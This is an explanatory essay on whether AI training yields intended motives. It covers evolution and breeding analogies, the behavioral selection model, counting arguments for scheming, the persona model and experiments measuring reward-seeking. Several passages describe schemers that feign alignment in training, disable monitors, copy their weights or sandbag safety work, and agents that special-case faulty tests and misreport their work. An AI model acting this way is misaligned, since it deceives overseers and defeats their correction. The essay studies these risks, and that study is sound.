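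Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence seems too strong. When the contraceptive pill became available, many women who had grown up without it started taking it. The new option was enough to separate desires they already had from their usual result, pregnancy. Pope would answer that adults keep learning, which is true, but so do some AI systems.

Lifetime learning also supports the warning that a learner's goals can differ from the signal that trained it. Reward signals in the brain help shape what people value, yet most people come to care about their friends or about music rather than the signals, though few would call that a bad outcome.

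### Why a small genome might matter

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a network can learn more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection adds to the genome in a thousand generations. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes of information, and selection can add only a few bits per generation. Models also learn different tasks. They predict text and solve artificial problems, while our ancestors had to survive in tribes.

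They believe these differences make kind AIs less likely. A genome is too small to specify every situation in which lying helps, so selection sometimes produced people who genuinely care about honesty. Similarly, a simple way for genes to make someone look like a good friend is to make them a real one. But gradient descent can store huge numbers of separate conversational patterns in a network, so the network might produce friendly text without any general motive to be friendly.

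In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that empathy arose because our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a model, which would explain why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. A network that starts from random parameters has no human-like brain to use this way, so they expect that even training it in a simulated tribe would not reproduce human kindness.

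This argument is better than the one from contraception because it identifies a mechanism that could make the outcomes differ. But gradient descent can also favour general solutions, as it did in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Training on many examples of honest answers might therefore produce general honesty, or it might produce a general habit of telling people what they want to hear, if the examples fit that equally well.

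Simplicia is more hopeful because training provides much more information than evolution did. Evolution had only one crude signal, the spread of genes, which left the details of human motivation to chance and circumstance. Developers can supply billions of examples of the output they want for a given input, which leaves much less room for strange drives.

Doomimir objects that developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for *seeming* good to people. Simplicia answers that most of a model's abilities come from imitating human text, and that a penalty often keeps the trained model close to the base model. This answer is reassuring if developers use only a little reinforcement learning, but less so if they leave out the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did, or if a model builds new strategies from familiar parts, as in Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter-rewriting task.

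### Selective breeding

Developers choose a model's training data and rewards, whereas nobody chose the conditions in which early humans evolved. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training with dog breeding. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Most breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. Breeders wanted friendly companions, so it isn't a failure of breeding that dogs don't try to maximise their fitness.

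The post argues that gradient descent should work even better than breeding, since it can adjust every weight on every example, while breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear. Simplicia makes a similar comparison and doubts that anyone could breed an animal to speak perfect English.

Breeding can also produce traits the breeder didn't want. Doomimir mentions experimenters who selected insects for small populations and got insects that ate one another's larvae. He also mentions that hens selected for laying the most eggs in a shared coop became more aggressive and made their neighbours less productive.

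Suppose nine hens share a coop and each lays 5 eggs a week. A bully lays one extra egg a week but makes each of the other eight lay a quarter of an egg less. In any coop with both kinds of hen, the bullies lay more, so a breeder who picks the best layers picks bullies. Once all nine hens are bullies, each lays 4 eggs a week, and the coop produces 36 instead of 45.

Simplicia replies that such results surprise only people who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. In this example, a breeder who compared the totals of whole coops would have favoured the peaceful hens, but would first have had to realise that bullying was possible. It is harder to foresee every such problem in a language model, whose behaviour varies in many more ways than a hen's.

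Traits that don't affect the selection criterion are also free to vary. Tigers are bright orange, which does little harm to their camouflage because their prey can barely tell orange from green. Similarly, a trait that training doesn't measure could be harmless during training but matter once the model has more options.

Dogs are a limited guide to such cases, because breeders started with a social animal and never produced one more intelligent than themselves. The post acknowledges that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might not be safe, because it might replace humans with ideal owners who loved it and played with it more.

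Developers can correct mistakes much faster than breeders. If a model behaves badly in some situation, they can add thousands of examples of better behaviour, while a breeder might need dozens of generations. They can also test the model with inputs designed to mislead it and partly inspect its internal workings. However, they can only correct the faults they find. A realistic test of what a model would do if it could seize power is especially difficult, because a model intelligent enough to succeed might recognise that the opportunity was fake. Corrections can also hide a fault, as the accidental penalty on Gemini's written reasoning did.

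### When selection favours selfish traits

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks made a different evolutionary argument, about competition between many AI systems rather than the training of one. He argued that companies will copy and improve the most successful systems, and that natural selection will therefore make AIs selfish and eager to dominate.

Boudry and Friederich reply that *blind* selection tends to produce this. In the wild, an animal that protects itself and gathers resources usually leaves more offspring. Under domestication, humans decide which animals breed, and an animal that is aggressive towards people may not be allowed to. Companies similarly decide which AI systems to copy, change or withdraw, so GPT-5 didn't arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

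A domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, because an army might deliberately select AIs for lethality. But Boudry and Friederich think selection would favour selfishness mainly if AIs went "feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human control. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

Competition between companies could still produce results that nobody wants. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation became safer in a competitive market, partly because airlines lose customers after accidents. They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than aircraft and that engineers understand it less well. Breeders also worked without understanding genes, and some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. But Boudry and Friederich argue that selection by people who poorly understand what they are selecting still differs from blind selection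 for selfishness.

The aviation example is less reassuring about faults that customers can't see. Customers notice plane crashes, but a model that flatters its users may sell well because of the flattery.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that knows how humans select systems and hides its selfishness. They reply that an AI would need a selfish motive before it had a reason to hide one, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but an unintended goal that arose during training could also give an AI a reason to deceive people, even if the goal wasn't selfish, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich leave that argument outside the scope of their paper, so their case against Hendrycks doesn't address most of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

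### What a single case can establish

Human evolution shows that a selection process can produce intelligent agents that don't pursue what it selected for. This one example is enough to refute the idea that training on a reward *must* produce an agent that wants that reward. Doomimir and Simplicia both reject this idea.

One example isn't enough to estimate how often the mismatch happens. Billions of people share nearly all of their genes and evolutionary history, so they are closer to one trial than to billions of independent ones. Other animals add little evidence because they lack the concept of fitness and so couldn't have adopted it as a goal. If Pope is right about lifetime learning, the process in that single trial was also quite unlike AI training.

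The human case is an even weaker guide to which goals a model will have. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human kindness depended on many accidents, including the influence of Christian universalism on the movement to end slavery. This is a good reason not to expect AIs to become kind automatically. But if small details mattered so much, we can't easily use the human outcome to predict the result of a process with very different details.

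Critics have asked whether comparing evolution to training predicts anything about neural networks besides disaster. One reply, *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, gives the example of adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a network. Attackers usually win this arms race, and arms races are also common in evolution. The parallel is reasonable, but it concerns opponents who adapt to each other and is not evidence about the goals of a trained model.

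Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence in a bad outcome therefore also depends on the claim that very few possible goals are compatible with human survival. Doomimir supposes that a good future might require getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right. If every combination of those bits were equally likely, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in $10^{30}$.

But training doesn't pick combinations at random. Of the roughly $10^{30}$ ways to label Mingard and colleagues' test images, only 5,051 contain two errors or fewer, yet the networks trained with SGD averaged fewer than two errors. Training can find a very rare solution when the data and the network's inductive bias both favour it. However, those test images resembled the training images, and developers have no comparable set of correct answers for situations where an AI is far more powerful than it was during training.

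## Predicting a model's motives from what training rewards

A forecaster can ask which motives a particular training set-up would strengthen, instead of arguing from evolution. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside a model that affects what the model does in some situations. For example, a pattern in a cleaning robot might trigger a grab whenever there is rubbish straight ahead. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions would change without it. The paper's central claim is that a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

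In this model, a motive is a pattern that favours actions the AI expects to bring about some outcome. The definition is broad enough to include a motive to close every bracket in a program. Mallen and Shlegeris use the concept to predict behaviour, and don't claim that the network contains a separate part that wants things.

Their main example is a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates answers. They draw the process as a graph of causes and effects:

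1. The agent's actions determine which tests the code passes and how the reward model rates it.
2. The tests and the rating determine the reward.
3. The reward determines how much training strengthens the patterns behind those actions.
4. Strengthened patterns have more influence in deployment, when people put the model to work.
5. Influence in deployment can have further effects, such as long-term power, which would help with almost any distant goal. The stock example is making as many paperclips as possible.

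Training favours a motive more strongly when pursuing its target on the graph also increases the pattern's influence. Suppose the program also writes each reward to a log file, and an agent wants the number in the file to be high. If the agent can raise the number only by passing tests, training strengthens this motive. If the agent can edit the file, it can raise the number without earning any reward. So a motive's fitness also depends on what the agent can do.

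### Different motives with the same reward

Suppose a problem has ten tests, one of which wrongly expects an incorrect answer, and the reward model gives up to one point:

| Motive | What the agent does | Tests passed | Rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the user wants | Writes correct code and reports the faulty test | 9 | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Get a high reward | Adds a special case for the faulty test and a confident summary | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
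| Make paperclips in the distant future | The same | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| Pass every test and sound confident | The same | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 |

The agent that wants paperclips is a schemer. It plays along in training because it expects a high reward to preserve its goal until it has more power. The agent in the last row has a collection of narrow habits, none of which concerns reward or the future. The update depends only on the reward and the answer, so it can't favour any of these three motives over the others.

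A schemer, a reward-seeker and an agent with a patchwork of habits could behave very differently outside training. According to a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the patchwork agent is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently, whereas a schemer might disable the systems that monitor it. A competent reward-seeker would look for creative new ways to get reward as they became available. People who see a model cheat on tests therefore can't tell from the cheating alone how worried to be.

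Scheming doesn't always lead to high reward. A schemer might give up reward to copy its weights to another computer or to do deliberately poor work on safety research. It might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity, and training would then weaken the motive.

There are also several motives close to reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) describes agents that want a high reward for the whole task, agents that want only their current action reinforced, and agents that want to be deployed, whatever their reward. When a task gives a single reward at the end, all three would usually act alike. Developers could expose some of them with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the model a high reward for bad behaviour that will lead them to retrain or reject it. An agent that cares only about reward would accept, while a schemer or an agent that wants to be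 deployed would refuse.

### Why the intended motive falls short

In the table, the agent that does what the user wants scores 1.3 points less than the others. Under GRPO, a much smaller difference could have the same effect, because the method divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers in a group of eight score 9.6 and four score 10.9, their advantages are −1 and +1, and they would be the same if the scores were 9.60 and 9.61. A slight flaw in the reward can therefore steadily discourage honest work whenever it determines which answers score higher.

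Developers can correct the tests or finish training with carefully checked examples. They can also change the instructions to allow the behaviour that training rewards, as in inoculation prompting.

Mallen and Shlegeris leave open the possibility that the intended motive survives training. It could persist alongside a few habits that exploit faulty tests, and training doesn't push against it if the model never samples the special case. Training might also change the agent's beliefs about what users want instead of its motive, so that it still tries to please them but thinks they prefer special cases. If a user then explained that they didn't want special cases, this agent would stop writing them, while a reward-seeker would continue for as long as doing so earned reward.

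Testing a model before release also selects among motives. Developers can reject or retrain a model that cheats visibly, which makes plain reward-seeking less likely. But repeated retraining may favour an agent that avoids detection. Redwood Research describes a developer whose methods keep producing visibly misaligned models. The developer can release one anyway, train harder against the warning signs or fall behind competitors.

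### What could break the tie

If several motives earn the maximum reward, something else must determine which one the model has. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which the final probability of a hypothesis depends on both its prior probability and the evidence. Reward corresponds to the evidence. They consider several influences on the prior, which favor different motives.

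Simplicity seems to favour a single goal that covers every task, since a network may need fewer parameters to represent it than a long list of habits. Speed favours the habits, because an agent that acts on habit doesn't have to work out what would be rewarded. Scheming takes an extra step of reasoning, from the distant goal to the need for reward. Speed can matter even without a penalty for slow answers, because a transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps per token.

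Redwood Research adds that a schemer needs some computation that amounts to "seek reward only while it helps the long-term goal". If that condition never makes a difference in training, it might gradually disappear and leave a plain reward-seeker. Weight decay or interference from other updates would have to cause this, because gradient descent alone wouldn't.

The variety of training tasks could matter as well. *Physics of RL* offers a toy model of this. Let $p$ be the probability that a model reasons about reward, $R$ its average reward when it does, and $L$ its average reward when it relies on habits specific to the task. Then

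$$\text{average reward} = pR + (1-p)L.$$

In a simplified version, the habits have to be learned separately for each of $N$ kinds of task, but all the tasks strengthen the same tendency to reason about reward. While $p$ is small, the policy gradient gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx N p^2 (R-L),$$

so $1/p$ falls at the rate $N(R-L)$. Suppose $p$ starts at 1%, and the lead $R-L$ shrinks steadily from 0.4 to zero over 50 units of time as the habits improve. With one kind of task, $1/p$ falls only from 100 to 90, and reasoning about reward stays rare. With twenty kinds, it takes over well before the lead disappears. If $p$ started at 0.1%, this would take about ten times as many kinds of task.

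Nobody has tested the model on a real training run. It also assumes that reasoning about reward gives better results at first, and that what an AI learns about reward in one task carries over to others. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks, though it has nothing to do with reward. Variety in training therefore favours general skills and motives, which could include the intended motive.

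### Counting possible goals

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith gives another argument for expecting schemers, based on how many different goals could produce one. An agent that earns a high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as the reward itself or the task its developers intended. But nearly any long-term goal could give a capable agent a reason to behave well in training. Schemers' goals therefore far outnumber the other goals that lead to a high reward. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version of the argument: there seem to be many routes to a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

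Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, yet trained networks such as Mingard and colleagues' digit classifier usually succeed. Because counting predicts generalisation so badly, Belrose and Pope see no reason to trust its predictions about goals.

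Defenders of the counting argument can answer that solutions should be weighted by their volume in parameter space, which removes the false prediction if the volume hypothesis is right. But nobody knows how much volume schemers occupy, so the weighted version doesn't establish the argument's conclusion. A commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's post similarly objected that a counting argument is invalid unless it includes some claim about which solutions neural networks tend to learn.

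The counting argument for scheming depends on how many extra bits it takes to specify each long-term goal, which nobody has measured. Suppose each extra bit halves a goal's probability. Picking out one of 1,024 long-term goals takes ten bits, so each is 1/1,024 as probable as a goal that needs no extra bits. Together they are exactly as probable as that one goal, so their number gives schemers no advantage. But if pretraining had already given the network representations of all 1,024, each might need almost no extra bits, and their number would then give schemers a large advantage.

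### Habits that never become a goal

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner challenged the assumption that an agent trained on reward will come to want it. He described reward as a chisel that gradually shapes habits of thought. In GRPO, for example, the advantage only determines how much an update changes the probability of an answer. The method doesn't require the model to receive that number as an input or to have a concept of reward.

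Developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level, but it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention this well-known case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

Turner also distinguishes wanting reward from exploiting a badly specified task. An agent that writes the expected answers into its code wouldn't necessarily tamper with its reward, or choose a high reward for an unfinished task over no reward for a finished one. But he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already produce reasoning about it, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen.

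The habits Turner describes would count as a patchwork in Mallen and Shlegeris's model, so the two views are partly compatible. They conflict over path dependence, the idea that a model's final motives depend on the order in which it learned things. Suppose a model tries a crude way of cheating early in training, and a penalty makes it stop. A subtler version would have earned more reward than honest work, but the model never tries it. Knowing which behaviour earns the most reward wouldn't help predict how this run ends.

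Mallen and Shlegeris's graph describes a single attempt at a task, as if the same analysis applied throughout training. If every update depends heavily on the patterns earlier updates left behind, one graph isn't enough. They consider this somewhat plausible, and concede that their model would then do little to predict an AI's motives.

The concession is worth taking seriously. Under the ordinary policy gradient, when behaviours earn equal reward, the one that was more common early in training comes to dominate, and the same could happen with motives that earn equal reward.

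*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges another gap. An AI may revise its goals by reflecting on them, or pick up goals from other copies of itself through shared memory. The post says reflection might even turn out to be the main source of AI motives, but the graph leaves it out.

### Characters learned from text

Pretraining could also settle the tie before reinforcement learning begins. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. On this view, the effect of a training example can be predicted by asking what sort of character would answer the question that way.

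Treating fine-tuning as updating on evidence about the Assistant's character offers another explanation of emergent misalignment. Suppose a model starts with odds of 98 to 2 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and a malicious character is 20 times as likely to slip a security flaw into a user's code. Training on one example of this changes the odds to 98 to 40, and a second example changes them to 98 to 800, or about an 89% chance that the Assistant is malicious. If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the odds would hardly change, which would explain why inoculation prompting works. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating.

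Some of the evidence Marks and colleagues cite concerns motives that rewards probably did not produce. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded this goal, which is a cliché of writing about AI. They also cite a study of GPT-4o that found an internal feature controlling emergent misalignment. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

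But in Li, Dai and colleagues' experiments, changing only the format of the training examples roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. Characters don't explain this drop, because the content still suggested the same bad character. Overlap between similar inputs explains it better.

If the persona model is right, we should predict a model's motives by counting the characters in its training text, not all possible goals. This makes an alien goal unlikely, but fiction also contains many villainous AIs. Marks and colleagues therefore suggest adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data.

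The Assistant's character may not account for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. At one extreme, the network may only simulate the character, much as an operating system runs a program. At the other, it may have goals of its own and play the Assistant as a role. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters has that aim.

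In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. Asked to continue the *user's* text, the model gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the probability problem and 1% to the other. Across 50 versions, the base model typically gave each side about 50%. Later training therefore affected more than the Assistant's own lines, but the result doesn't show whether a character or something else was responsible.

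Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could make models less like characters from text. They didn't notice the persona model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially, but that is their impression rather than a measured result.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that current misbehaviour increasingly resembles a motive to score well. Models write expected test answers into their code, train on test data and play down problems in their work. A collection of separate habits could produce the same behaviour, so telling the two apart requires an experiment that changes what a model expects to be rewarded.

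Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran one. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores the model. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't reliable, because some models recognised the set-up as a test and did what they thought the testers wanted. The researchers therefore taught the preferences through fine-tuning:

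1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared their styles.

The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader likes and what users like. If they described only the grader's taste, a model that wanted to please users might assume the users shared it.

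The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then applied the method to models from four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their responses to conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

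Another test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
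| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. The main change came when the model learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which made it keep its promise even though the leadership wanted the task finished. Honesty that depends on a grader may not last where the model expects nobody to check.

Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

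These results suggest that the models had more than fixed coding habits, since new information about the grader changed what they did. The results don't meet Turner's stricter standard, because no model had to choose between the task and the reward signal itself. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks. The fine-tuning may also have changed more than the models' beliefs.

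The experiment also can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, because a schemer that wants to survive training must also care about what the grader rewards. An honest test could in principle distinguish them, but only if the model believed the offer.
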